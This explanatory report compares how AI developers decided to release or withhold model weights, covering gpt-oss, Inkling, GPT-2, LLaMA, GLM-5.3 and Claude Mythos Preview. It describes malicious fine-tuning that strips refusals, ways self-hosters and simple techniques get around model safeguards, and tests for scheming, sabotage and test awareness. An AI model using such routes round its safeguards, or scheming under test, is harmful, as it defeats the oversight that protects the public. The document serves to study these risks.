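Wallace and colleagues give two reasons. Gpt-oss was far below the threshold, and a little more training was unlikely to add much because its ordinary training had already included many programming and research tasks. The model did no better than OpenAI's earlier models in the usual tests, and it scored two percentage points below o4-mini at reproducing code changes made by OpenAI's staff.

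The hacking experiment partly supports the second reason, because extra training did not fix the model's general weaknesses there either. But OpenAI only predicted the effect of fine-tuning for self-improvement, whereas it measured the effect for biology and hacking.

### The decision to publish

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed the results. It concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even after malicious fine-tuning. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

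OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with existing open models to judge whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It decided the release would not, because on most tests at least one existing open model scored close to gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues describe the added risk as small but not zero.

The reference models changed while OpenAI was making this comparison. At first it mainly used DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Then Alibaba released Qwen3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2. OpenAI added both and concluded that they had caught up with gpt-oss. SecureBio had finished its analysis by then, so this conclusion depends on OpenAI's own tests. If OpenAI had been ready to publish a few weeks earlier, gpt-oss would have looked like a bigger advance.

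On TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss scored clearly higher than all three open models even before malicious fine-tuning. That is a reason for caution, because the test covers practical skills that a novice lacks. But OpenAI did not maliciously fine-tune the other models. Doing so would probably have raised their scores, so the fine-tuned gpt-oss's real lead is likely smaller than the table shows.

The tests could also have missed some of what gpt-oss can do. Wallace and colleagues had fairly little training data, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and they gave the model only simple tools. Most of the biology questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work.

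Outside experts mostly praised the process. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher whom thezvi quotes, credited OpenAI with fine-tuning the model, getting useful outside feedback and disclosing which advice it had rejected. He added that OpenAI had once promised tests this rigorous for all its frontier models, but didn't run them and quietly dropped the promise. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was mostly satisfied with the biology tests and thought the release made the world safer on balance. He still saw about a 25% chance that people would later judge the model to have been High. thezvi approved of combining an absolute limit with a comparative one, but thought one biology result looked like a substantial jump and worried that developers would repeat the process with each new model.

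### METR's review

Before the release, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang for outside reviews of its method. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account.

The review was deliberately narrow. OpenAI wanted recommendations on catastrophic risk that would improve the fine-tuning or add tests and could be carried out within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or consider whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

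METR also gave its advice before seeing results for gpt-oss. OpenAI sent the reviewers a draft of the paper, details of the training data, and early results and test transcripts from a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini. The reviewers then met with OpenAI researchers for an hour. OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments afterwards, taking the advice into account.

METR made 17 recommendations: seven on drawing out the model's abilities, six on additional tests, one on safeguards and three requests for information. It marked six as urgent:

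| Urgent recommendation | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA gives reliable results | Corrected a version that had overestimated performance and retested all the models |
| Train the model on data more like ProtocolQA | Added laboratory procedures with deliberate errors |
| Show how scores change with more computing time | Added charts to the paper |
| State what money, skills and data the attacker has | Described the attacker in the paper |
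| Separate refusals from a lack of ability | Published results for a version with refusals removed |
| Publish and justify clear criteria for High capability | Explained why it used ProtocolQA, but published no criteria |

METR considers the first five implemented and the last only partly addressed. Without these changes, OpenAI would have relied on a flawed version of its most important test and trained the model less thoroughly for it.

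The total number of changes is less clear. METR writes that OpenAI indicated in the model card that it had adopted 9 of the 17 recommendations, but METR's own table adds up to 8. The request for clear criteria may explain the difference, since OpenAI lists it as implemented. The card has no separate figure for METR. OpenAI counts 22 recommendations from all three reviewers and reports acting on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had called urgent.

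The two sets of figures also conflict on urgent recommendations. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other two reviewers made only five. But METR called six of its own urgent, which leaves six urgent ones for the other two, more than they made in total. OpenAI may have merged overlapping recommendations, but it doesn't explain how it counted.

OpenAI explains why it rejected three urgent recommendations but does not list the other eight it turned down. METR's table shows that OpenAI did not implement four of METR's six proposals for additional tests, but does not identify those tests.

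### ProtocolQA and the unpublished thresholds

ProtocolQA mattered so much because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had fallen short of the expert baseline in earlier testing. OpenAI had placed o3 below the High threshold but close to it, so a new model that beat the baseline on all four tests might have counted as High. An error in ProtocolQA could therefore have changed the conclusion about gpt-oss.

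Public information about the test was incomplete. Reed and colleagues checked OpenAI's earlier report on o3 against the STREAM reporting standard and found that its account of ProtocolQA met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, some only in part.

One recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI refused, arguing that the test measured something its other tests missed. This was reasonable, but it also kept one of the main results showing that gpt-oss fell short of experts. The model also fell short of experts on TroubleshootingBench, so the conclusion depends less on a single test.

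Readers can't tell from these scores where OpenAI sets its threshold for High. The fine-tuned model scored 75.7% on tacit knowledge, above one expert baseline and below the other. OpenAI doesn't say which baseline counts, or how many tests a model must pass to be rated High. It gives an "indicative threshold" of 36.4% for TroubleshootingBench but doesn't explain how much weight that result carries.

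METR asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI answered that it makes a holistic judgement based on test results, possible attacks, safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or the registration procedure.

Pre-registration means writing down a rule before seeing the results, so that nobody can adjust it to get the answer they want. Researchers in other fields usually file this plan with a registry, so others can later check whether they followed it. An internal record may still help OpenAI's staff stick to their rule, but outsiders can't see whether the company set the thresholds before it tested gpt-oss, changed them during testing or overrode them in the final judgement.

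Readers have to use o3 as a substitute for the missing threshold. OpenAI had decided that o3 was below High, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally scored no better than o3. This is useful evidence about how the two models compare, but it can't show that OpenAI was right about o3, because that decision also depended on thresholds it had not published.

OpenAI requested only one material change to METR's account. When discussing its request for clear criteria, METR had mentioned differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because it regards drafts as confidential. METR did so and says its conclusions stayed the same, but readers don't know how the draft differed.

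METR would ideally like developers to publish their thresholds and keep them the same from one model to the next. It accepts that new tests make this difficult, and suggests that developers could instead show updated thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before using them. OpenAI could have shown METR its updated thresholds in advance without making them public, since METR had already signed a nondisclosure agreement.

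### Inkling

AI models' dangerous abilities had advanced a long way by the time Thinking Machines Lab, a US company led by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, released its first open-weight model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. That April, Anthropic had reported that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Thinking Machines Lab stated in its launch announcement, *Inkling* (2026), that its model was not the strongest available, open or closed.

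In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), published 16 days after the weights, Thinking Machines Lab explains that it mainly asked whether Inkling would add material risk to what existing open-weight models already posed. The company accepted that matching other models was not enough, and also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of adapting it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. This was sensible because Inkling can interpret pictures, whereas gpt-oss handles only text, which OpenAI had counted as a limit on its usefulness in a laboratory.

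Thinking Machines began with three groups of internal tests. The first measured Inkling's knowledge of weapons and hacking and its ability to apply that knowledge in realistic settings. The second covered a broader range of harmful requests, including tasks in which the model uses tools. The third paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, using text, images and audio in 17 languages. The company reports that Inkling's results were comparable to those of other open-weight models.

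Four outside organisations had access to the model before release:

- **Scale AI** looked for general misuse and violations of the company's rules for the model.
- **Handshake AI** tested conversations with vulnerable users, including ones about suicide, eating disorders and child safety.
- **Far.ai** tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
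- **Apollo Research** tested for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested.

These organisations tested the model itself, whereas METR reviewed OpenAI's method. They also covered loss of control, which was outside METR's review. But METR's account has the advantage of showing publicly where METR and OpenAI disagreed.

Thinking Machines Lab also ran a fine-tuning study to find out what Inkling could do in the worst case. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions versions with their refusals suppressed, which corresponds to the first stage of OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning. The card doesn't make clear whether the company then trained Inkling for harmful tasks. Without that second stage, a study would measure what the model could already do but not what an attacker could add through further training.

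Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. The model card contains three safety scores, all from public benchmarks. Inkling scored 78.0% on the adversarial part of FORTRESS, which tests whether a model resists harmful requests related to security and public safety. It scored 95.9% on the benign part, which tests whether a model still answers harmless questions on similar subjects. It scored 98.6% on StrongREJECT, which tests resistance to known jailbreaks.

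The first score is the most informative. It was the highest among the six open-weight models in the card, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36.0% on the same test. The models barely differ on StrongREJECT, where all nine in the card, open and closed, scored between 98.0% and 99.8%.

All three scores measure how the published version responds to requests. They are useful to a business that wants to build a chatbot, but they don't show what Inkling can do once someone removes its refusals. The card gives only written conclusions, without scores, for the dangerous abilities, which mattered more to the decision. In *Inkling*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) remarked that the card was much shorter than those he was used to from US laboratories.

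Thinking Machines Lab later staged the release of Inkling 2 Small, the first model in its second generation. According to *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (5 November 2026), the company offered the model through its own service and withheld the weights until outside testers had finished. It planned to publish the weights the following week, so it evidently expected the tests to go well, but it could still have decided not to.

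### What readers can check

Both gpt-oss-120b and Inkling are available to download, so outsiders can test how the published versions behave. They have much less information for judging the private tests behind each decision to release the weights.

| Model | What a reader can check | What a reader must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | The assumed attacker and the outline of the training | That OpenAI brought out the model's full ability |
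| gpt-oss-120b | Scores for the fine-tuned model, named rivals and human experts | The private questions, the transcripts and the altered weights behind those scores |
| gpt-oss-120b | METR's urgent recommendations and OpenAI's responses | The thresholds for High, when OpenAI set them and whether it followed them |
| Inkling | The three safety scores, by running the same public benchmarks | The dangerous-ability results that the card gives only in words |
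| Inkling | Which organisations tested the model, and in which areas | That their tests, and the company's own fine-tuning, were thorough enough |
| Inkling | General abilities compared with named open and closed models | The company's judgement of how much added risk is "material" |

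## Releasing in stages, from GPT-2 to GLM-5.3

In a staged release, a developer widens access to a model step by step. Thinking Machines Lab did this when it withheld the weights of Inkling 2 Small until outside testers had finished. OpenAI made the practice well known with GPT-2 in 2019. The most closely examined recent case is GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai announced in August 2026 and published two weeks later.

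One reason to release a capable hacking model in stages is to let security teams use it to find and fix flaws in their own software before everyone else gets it. The wait has to be long enough for them to fix the flaws as well as find them. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, and users then need time to install the update.

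A developer can also gather evidence of misuse during a stage if it offers the model to customers on its own servers. Vetted partners can show what the model is able to do, but they provide much less evidence of what criminals will try to do with it, because the developer picked partners who were unlikely to abuse it.

The developer can also still change its mind. It can't take back published weights, so every earlier step is a chance to stop.

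### A stage or only a delay

That chance is real only if some result could have led the developer to refuse. The clearest sign is a criterion that the developer wrote down before the stage began. For instance, it might commit to not publishing a model if a copy without refusals can break into any of five simulated company networks. A developer that names a release date and promises to finish its safety work by then may have delayed the release without making it depend on the test results.

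A staged release needs more than a written criterion. Testers need time to run the tests the criterion depends on, someone outside the team that built the model should have the power to block the release, and the developer has to report the test results. Access during the stage must also be limited in a way that reduces the danger in question, because withholding the weights doesn't slow down an attacker who can get the same help through a subscription.

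Developers can reasonably object that they don't know which dangers to test for until people have used the model. A rule about the wrong danger could give false comfort. But a developer can revise a published rule and explain the change, and outsiders still learn more from that than from having no rule. Delaying a release without a criterion can also be worthwhile, because defenders get more time even if the developer was never prepared to withhold the weights.

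### GPT-2's four sizes

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues a text from its opening lines. The company feared people would use it to write fake news, spam and abusive posts, or to impersonate others. It published only the smallest of four versions at first and released the rest over the next nine months.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Evidence OpenAI cited |
|---|---|---|
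| 14 February | 124 million | Samples of the largest model's writing, and a list of likely misuses |
| May | 355 million | How easily people could get coherent text from each size, signs of real use, the chance that others would build an equivalent, and expert advice |
| 20 August | 774 million | A Cornell survey in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for New York Times articles |
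| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Slightly higher credibility than the previous size (6.91 out of 10, up from 6.72), work on misuse and detection, and no strong evidence of misuse so far |

OpenAI made good use of the intervals between releases by sharing the larger versions with outside research groups, whose findings make up much of the evidence in the later rows.

Some of the evidence from November counted against publishing. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI considered its own detector, which recognised about 95% of the largest model's output, too unreliable to use alone. OpenAI published the model anyway. It had listed the factors it was weighing but never said what finding would have led it to keep the model private, so readers couldn't tell how close these results came to changing the decision.

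By then, withholding the model would have achieved less, because two researchers from Brown University had published their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy in August. They estimated that reproducing it would cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. Once someone else publishes an equivalent model, the original developer can no longer give defenders much more time to prepare by withholding its own.

### LLaMA's leak and the missing Llama 2 model

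Meta released LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it had approved, under a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone on the forum 4chan posted a link to the files. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could no longer control who had the model.

With a gated download like this one, the developer can no longer stop the release once the first recipient has the file. To keep that option, it has to let testers work on machines it controls, which is possible even for tests that require fine-tuning.

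In July 2023 Meta made Llama 2 much more widely available, in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Meta held back a 34-billion-parameter version because it had not had time to red-team the model sufficiently. In Meta's safety results, the chat version of that model gave unsafe answers more often than the chat versions of the other three sizes.

Meta's explanation comes close to a proper criterion because it tied the release to specific unfinished work. Meta never released the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. But five weeks after the Llama 2 release, it released a version of Code Llama, a programming model, made by training the withheld base model further on code. Meta ran separate safety tests on Code Llama, and problems in a chat model may not carry over to a programming model. But a company that withholds a model should also say what it will do with models built from it.

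### Why Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3

Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights. The model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all the improvement came from post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a finished product. In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai writes that during this training "cyber capability developed faster than we expected".

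Z.ai calls the ability "emergent", but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company had deliberately let the model practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. According to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the surprise seems to have been how good the model became at exploiting flaws, which means turning them into working attacks. One could reasonably expect a developer that trains a model for security work to set a limit for attack skills beforehand.

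By Z.ai's own scores, GLM-5.3 improved on GLM-5.2 more at building attacks than at finding flaws. On CyberGym, where a model has to find known flaws in source code and confirm them, the score rose from 77.2% to 84.5%. On ExploitBench, where it has to build attacks, the score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. With a six-hour limit, GLM-5.2 completed 39 of the 869 attack-building tasks in ExploitGym, and GLM-5.3 completed 130.

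Several headlines focused on CyberGym, where GLM-5.3 narrowly beat Anthropic's best score of 83.8%. The lead was about 11 of the test's 1,507 tasks, and Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 only once, so the two models are effectively tied. It is also unclear which Anthropic model Z.ai compared it with. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, attribute the 83.8% to Claude Mythos 5, a restricted version of Claude Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, but Z.ai's card labels it "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)". If the safeguards were on, they may have lowered Anthropic's score.

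### Who could use the model during the delay

Z.ai gave selected security partners early access in controlled environments. It planned to reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users through a "trusted access" programme.

Ordinary customers could already use the model too. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that GLM-5.3 was available through Z.ai's coding subscription, which started at $18 a month. The delay therefore applied to the weights and, if the programme worked as planned, to the most dangerous functions. That is a sensible way to divide access. It could have given Z.ai evidence of misuse before it published the weights, but the model card includes no such evidence.

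OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reacted immediately to the delay. On 17 August he linked to Z.ai's announcement and warned that open-weight models with hacking skills close to the best would probably make cyber threats grow much faster. Z.ai kept to its timetable, publishing a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, on 27 August and the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August.

### What changed before publication

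Z.ai had said it would use the two weeks to complete its security assessments and strengthen the safeguards. At the announcement, it said it had already added several layers of protection. According to Baptista and Chen, these included systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, as well as training to refuse malicious tasks.

Refusal training is the only one of these protections that comes with the weights. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already warned in July, in its assessment of GLM-5.2 for NIST, that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist jailbreaks well. Restricting sensitive functions to verified users has the same weakness, since the weights contain the capabilities those functions rely on. Z.ai acknowledged in its announcement that it wouldn't be able to control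 how people changed or used the published model.

Nothing in the model card shows what the extra work achieved. The cyber scores are the same ones Z.ai announced on 14 August, so either the later work didn't change them or Z.ai didn't repeat the tests on the version it published. The card describes how Z.ai ran the capability tests, including the time limits and the websites the model could reach, but contains no safety results. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German article written the day after the release, accepts that Z.ai strengthened the model as promised but concludes that outsiders can't judge what the delay accomplished.

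Z.ai also gives no release criterion in the card and doesn't name a person or committee that approved publication. Press accounts of the release don't mention either. Z.ai may have had an internal rule and may have been willing to withhold the weights, but it announced roughly when they would appear before it finished the assessments. Without a published criterion, readers have no grounds for treating the two weeks as more than a delay.

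This falls short of what Z.ai recommends in the framework it wrote with Concordia AI. Z.ai doesn't state in the card which of the framework's three risk zones GLM-5.3 belongs to.

Even with a simple criterion, Z.ai would have had to make a hard choice about which test mattered more, preferably before it saw the scores. Under the tiers that DeepSeek set out in December, GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score would put the model at L2, because the score was higher than that of the best open-weight model in Z.ai's comparison and lower than those of the leading closed ones. Its CyberGym score matched or exceeded those of the closed models, which would put it at L3, where DeepSeek requires a safety margin.

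Concordia AI was more positive about the delay. Its researcher Gabriel Wagner told Reuters that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as a reason to postpone releasing weights, and he saw the delay as a sign that risk management in China was becoming more sophisticated. Concordia AI works with Z.ai, so it isn't a neutral observer. Still, by delaying publicly, Z.ai invited questions about how it used the time, which it could have avoided by releasing the weights immediately.

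The licence lets people use, alter, share and sell the model, much like the permissive MIT licence. It adds one safety condition, which requires some very large companies to pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use. According to KIberblick, the condition covers companies that host models for others and that, together with their affiliates, have revenue of more than $10 billion over twelve consecutive months. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to carry it out.

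The review could help if it made the largest cloud companies keep effective filters on the versions they host. It could also give Z.ai some control over its biggest commercial rivals. It doesn't apply to smaller hosting companies or people who run the model themselves, and GLM-5.3-Flash has an ordinary MIT licence without the condition.

### What outside assessors found

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, and Anthropic published one on 29 September. CAISI called the model "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" but found it clearly weaker than the best US models. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) compares the two sets of results. The table shows both next to Z.ai's own results.

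| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | ExploitBench, with partial credit | 54.4% | 78.0%, best closed model |
| CAISI | ExploitBench, with partial credit | 61.1% | 100%, best US model |
| Anthropic | ExploitBench, complete attacks only | 50 of 410 attempts (12%) | 56 of 410 (14%), Claude Mythos Preview |
| Z.ai | ExploitGym, six hours | 15.0% | 33.7%, best closed model |
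| CAISI | ExploitGym | 9.4% | 44.4%, best US model |
| Anthropic | Binary Exploitation, 100 tasks | 4% | 6%, Claude Mythos Preview |

The three ExploitBench results look contradictory mainly because the testers counted differently. Z.ai and CAISI gave partial credit and either combined three runs or used the best of the three. Anthropic scored each attempt separately and counted only complete attacks. A model can get more than halfway through an attack on average and still complete only about one attempt in eight.

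CAISI's results broadly confirm what Z.ai reported about its own model, with a somewhat higher score on one test and a lower score on the other. But CAISI found a much larger gap between GLM-5.3 and the best closed models than Z.ai did. It estimated the overall gap in hacking ability at about four months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, used a different index and estimated a longer gap.

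Anthropic chose an older model for comparison, Claude Mythos Preview, which it had declined to release generally in April because of its hacking ability. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) concludes that models of this kind are now available to malicious users. The differences between the two models in the table are small enough to be chance. On the 100-task test, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero, which Anthropic reads as a sign that GLM-5.3 has crossed a threshold. Four successes are weak evidence for that, because if two equally able models disagreed on only four tasks, one or the other would win all four about one time in eight.

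In one of Anthropic's practical trials, a researcher spent less than an hour of attention over a day directing GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in a popular browser. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another trial, GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known flaw in Chrome into a working attack after 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing, which would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. A skilled researcher chose the targets, so the trials are better evidence of how the models save experts time than of what a beginner could do with them.

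Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in most of their simulated tests but failed against safeguarded Claude models. They describe Z.ai's model as released "without meaningful safeguards" and, as Vonk points out, don't mention the two-week delay. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells only closed models, so it benefits if customers and governments see open weights as dangerous. Its findings on the model's abilities deserve more trust than its choice of emphasis, because organisations with no models to sell have reached similar conclusions.

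One of these, Japan's AI Safety Institute, reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). This is consistent with Z.ai's ExploitBench scores. The security research firm Irregular tested the model on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model. Even one success in several attempts may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

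All these assessments came out after the weights, so none could affect the decision to release them. CAISI published its assessment 20 days after the release. If Z.ai had given a similar assessor access on 14 August and waited about a week longer, it could have had an independent result before deciding. The assessor could have tested the model on Z.ai's servers without receiving a copy.

### Whether defenders gained

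Z.ai defended the release by arguing that security tools should also be available to small security teams and open-source developers, so that they don't have to depend on a few closed-model companies. It wrote that a world with open targets "must also have an open shield". Fasano and colleagues accept that the model can help defenders as well as attackers.

As evidence, the company reported 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, working with universities and Chinese security firms, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) mentions Android, Windows and macOS among the affected systems. The severity of the flaws is less certain. Axios described more than 1,000 of them as "critical and high", but the other report described these as only medium to high risk.

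Z.ai published these findings on the day it announced the model, so the work behind them was done before the two-week delay began. Some defenders therefore had more than two weeks' head start, although Axios credits the discoveries to Z.ai's GLM models in general, and earlier models may have made some of them. Two weeks was probably too short for flaws that partners found during the delay, because many software makers would still have been working on a fix when the weights were released.

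Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for vulnerabilities, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). The company promised to audit selected open-source projects and give their developers access to the model for defensive work. These programmes could be valuable, but Z.ai could run them all on its own servers without publishing the weights.

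The weights themselves help defenders who can't rely on a hosted model. Hugging Face turned to the open model GLM-5.2 in July when closed models refused to help. KIberblick describes a similar case, in which a commercial model refused to help an open-source developer analyse a flaw in the developer's own software.

But GLM-5.2 was already available for this work, so the benefit of publishing GLM-5.3 depends on what the new model added. Its score for finding flaws rose by 7 points and its score for exploiting them by 30. The 7-point increase is still useful, because the model now fails about a third fewer CyberGym tasks. Defenders also build attacks, to prove that flaws are real and to decide which to fix first. Even so, the model improved most at exploiting flaws, which is the skill attackers need most.

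Running the model is expensive, which limits the danger. The full version takes up about 1,500 gigabytes, and even the most compressed version KIberblick lists needs 217 gigabytes and loses quality. KIberblick argues that the release helps attackers less than the headlines suggest, because anyone who can afford such hardware could already have paid $20 for access to a commercial model. This argument underestimates the value of a private copy, since a commercial provider can refuse requests and close accounts. Attackers can also rent the hardware by the hour.

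Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that on 6 October, more than a month after the release, Nathan Lambert observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models. It is evidence against predictions of an immediate wave of attacks, but weaker evidence about the longer term, because victims may take months to discover a break-in and often can't tell which model an attacker used. OpenAI also cited a lack of strong evidence of misuse when it published the largest GPT-2, but it had looked for that evidence before this final release.

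## Decisions to keep weights closed

Within five weeks of GLM-5.3's release, a US government centre and a competitor of its developer, Z.ai, had tested the model and published results that differed from Z.ai's own. Outsiders can't check a model this way if its developer calls it too dangerous to release, because the developer decides who may test it. Most of the evidence of danger also stays inside the company.

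A developer may also benefit commercially from keeping weights closed. When a company announces that its model is too good at hacking for general release, customers and investors are likely to conclude that the company is ahead of its rivals. Keeping the weights closed also protects income from a paid service, whether or not the model is dangerous.

### What safety and commercial motives predict

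| Behaviour | If safety is the motive | If profit is the motive |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the strongest model's weights closed | Expected when tests show a danger | Expected whatever the tests show |
| Publishing an older or smaller model | Expected, because it adds little to what others have released | Expected, because it earns little and attracts developers |
| Warning the public about a model | Expected, so that defenders can prepare | Expected, because the warning advertises the model |
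| Turning away paying customers | Expected until safeguards are ready | Unexpected, unless the company can't serve everyone or gains from scarcity |
| Keeping weights closed after reassuring tests | Unexpected | Expected if the model earns money or contains trade secrets |

Closed weights and public warnings reveal little about a company's motives. A decision is better evidence of a safety motive if it lost the company sales or clearly followed from test results, but outsiders can only recognise the latter if the company publishes the results and the rule it applied. A company can also have both safety and commercial motives, and a warning that helps sales may still be true.

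### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic was choosing between ordinary paid access and access for selected organisations. Releasing the weights was not part of the decision, because Anthropic does not publish the weights of its main models.

The main evidence was a list of software flaws. In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company reported that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described three that the software's maintainers had already fixed:

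- A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.
- A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without noticing the problem.
- Several flaws in the Linux kernel, which the model combined by itself, let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

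In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that they were most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into working attacks and join them into a complete chain. This worried them more than its ability to find flaws, and they call it one of the main reasons for the limited release.

Outsiders could check the flaws that Anthropic described, but Anthropic couldn't safely publish the many that nobody had fixed. For these, it published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from the text of each description. Once Anthropic reveals a description, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed since April. This shows that Anthropic knew about the flaw by then, but not how much the search cost, how many false alarms the model raised or how much its human operators helped.

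Anthropic gave model access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It called this programme Project Glasswing and committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. After the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (the word fragments a model processes) sent to the model and $125 per million it generated.

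The restriction probably cost Anthropic sales, which makes it better evidence of a safety motive than its closed weights are. The $100 million in credits is weaker evidence, because Anthropic provides the computing itself at less than the credits' face value, and because they introduced some of the world's largest companies to its most expensive model. OpenAI was preparing a similar restricted release, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

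The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement in simulated attacks with many steps. AISI also found that the model couldn't reliably attack well-defended networks by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. These results matter because AISI doesn't sell AI models, but it could run the tests only because Anthropic had given it access.

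### Epoch AI's review

In June the research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence on the model in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The group reached different conclusions about the model's ability to find flaws and its ability to exploit them.

To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI found two reasons why some sceptics had argued that the models were equally good. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners, and several of the benchmarks were too easy to show a difference between the two models.

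The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just given defenders up to $100 million of computing to look for flaws, and with that budget an older model might have found many of the same ones. The security start-up AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it, though, depending on how much code the tester shows the model.

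The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. These improvements are useful because people have to check every report, but they are less dramatic than Anthropic suggested in its announcement.

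Epoch AI still depended partly on what others chose to publish. On ExploitBench, which tests how well models build attacks, it could download the full record of attempts for every model except the version of Mythos Preview that partners used. For that version, it had only the average scores on the benchmark's website.

### The wider release of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, nine weeks after restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes safeguards that redirected some requests from Fable 5 to a weaker model. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos 5, the version without the cybersecurity safeguards. In October it expanded its scheme for security professionals, who can now apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models.

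The release of Fable 5 broadly matches the plan Anthropic announced in April, to develop better safeguards and then offer models of this class widely. But a company interested only in profit would also have wanted to start selling as soon as it could. Anthropic didn't say in that announcement how well the safeguards would have to work, so readers couldn't check whether Fable 5 met a standard or Anthropic simply decided that nine weeks was long enough.

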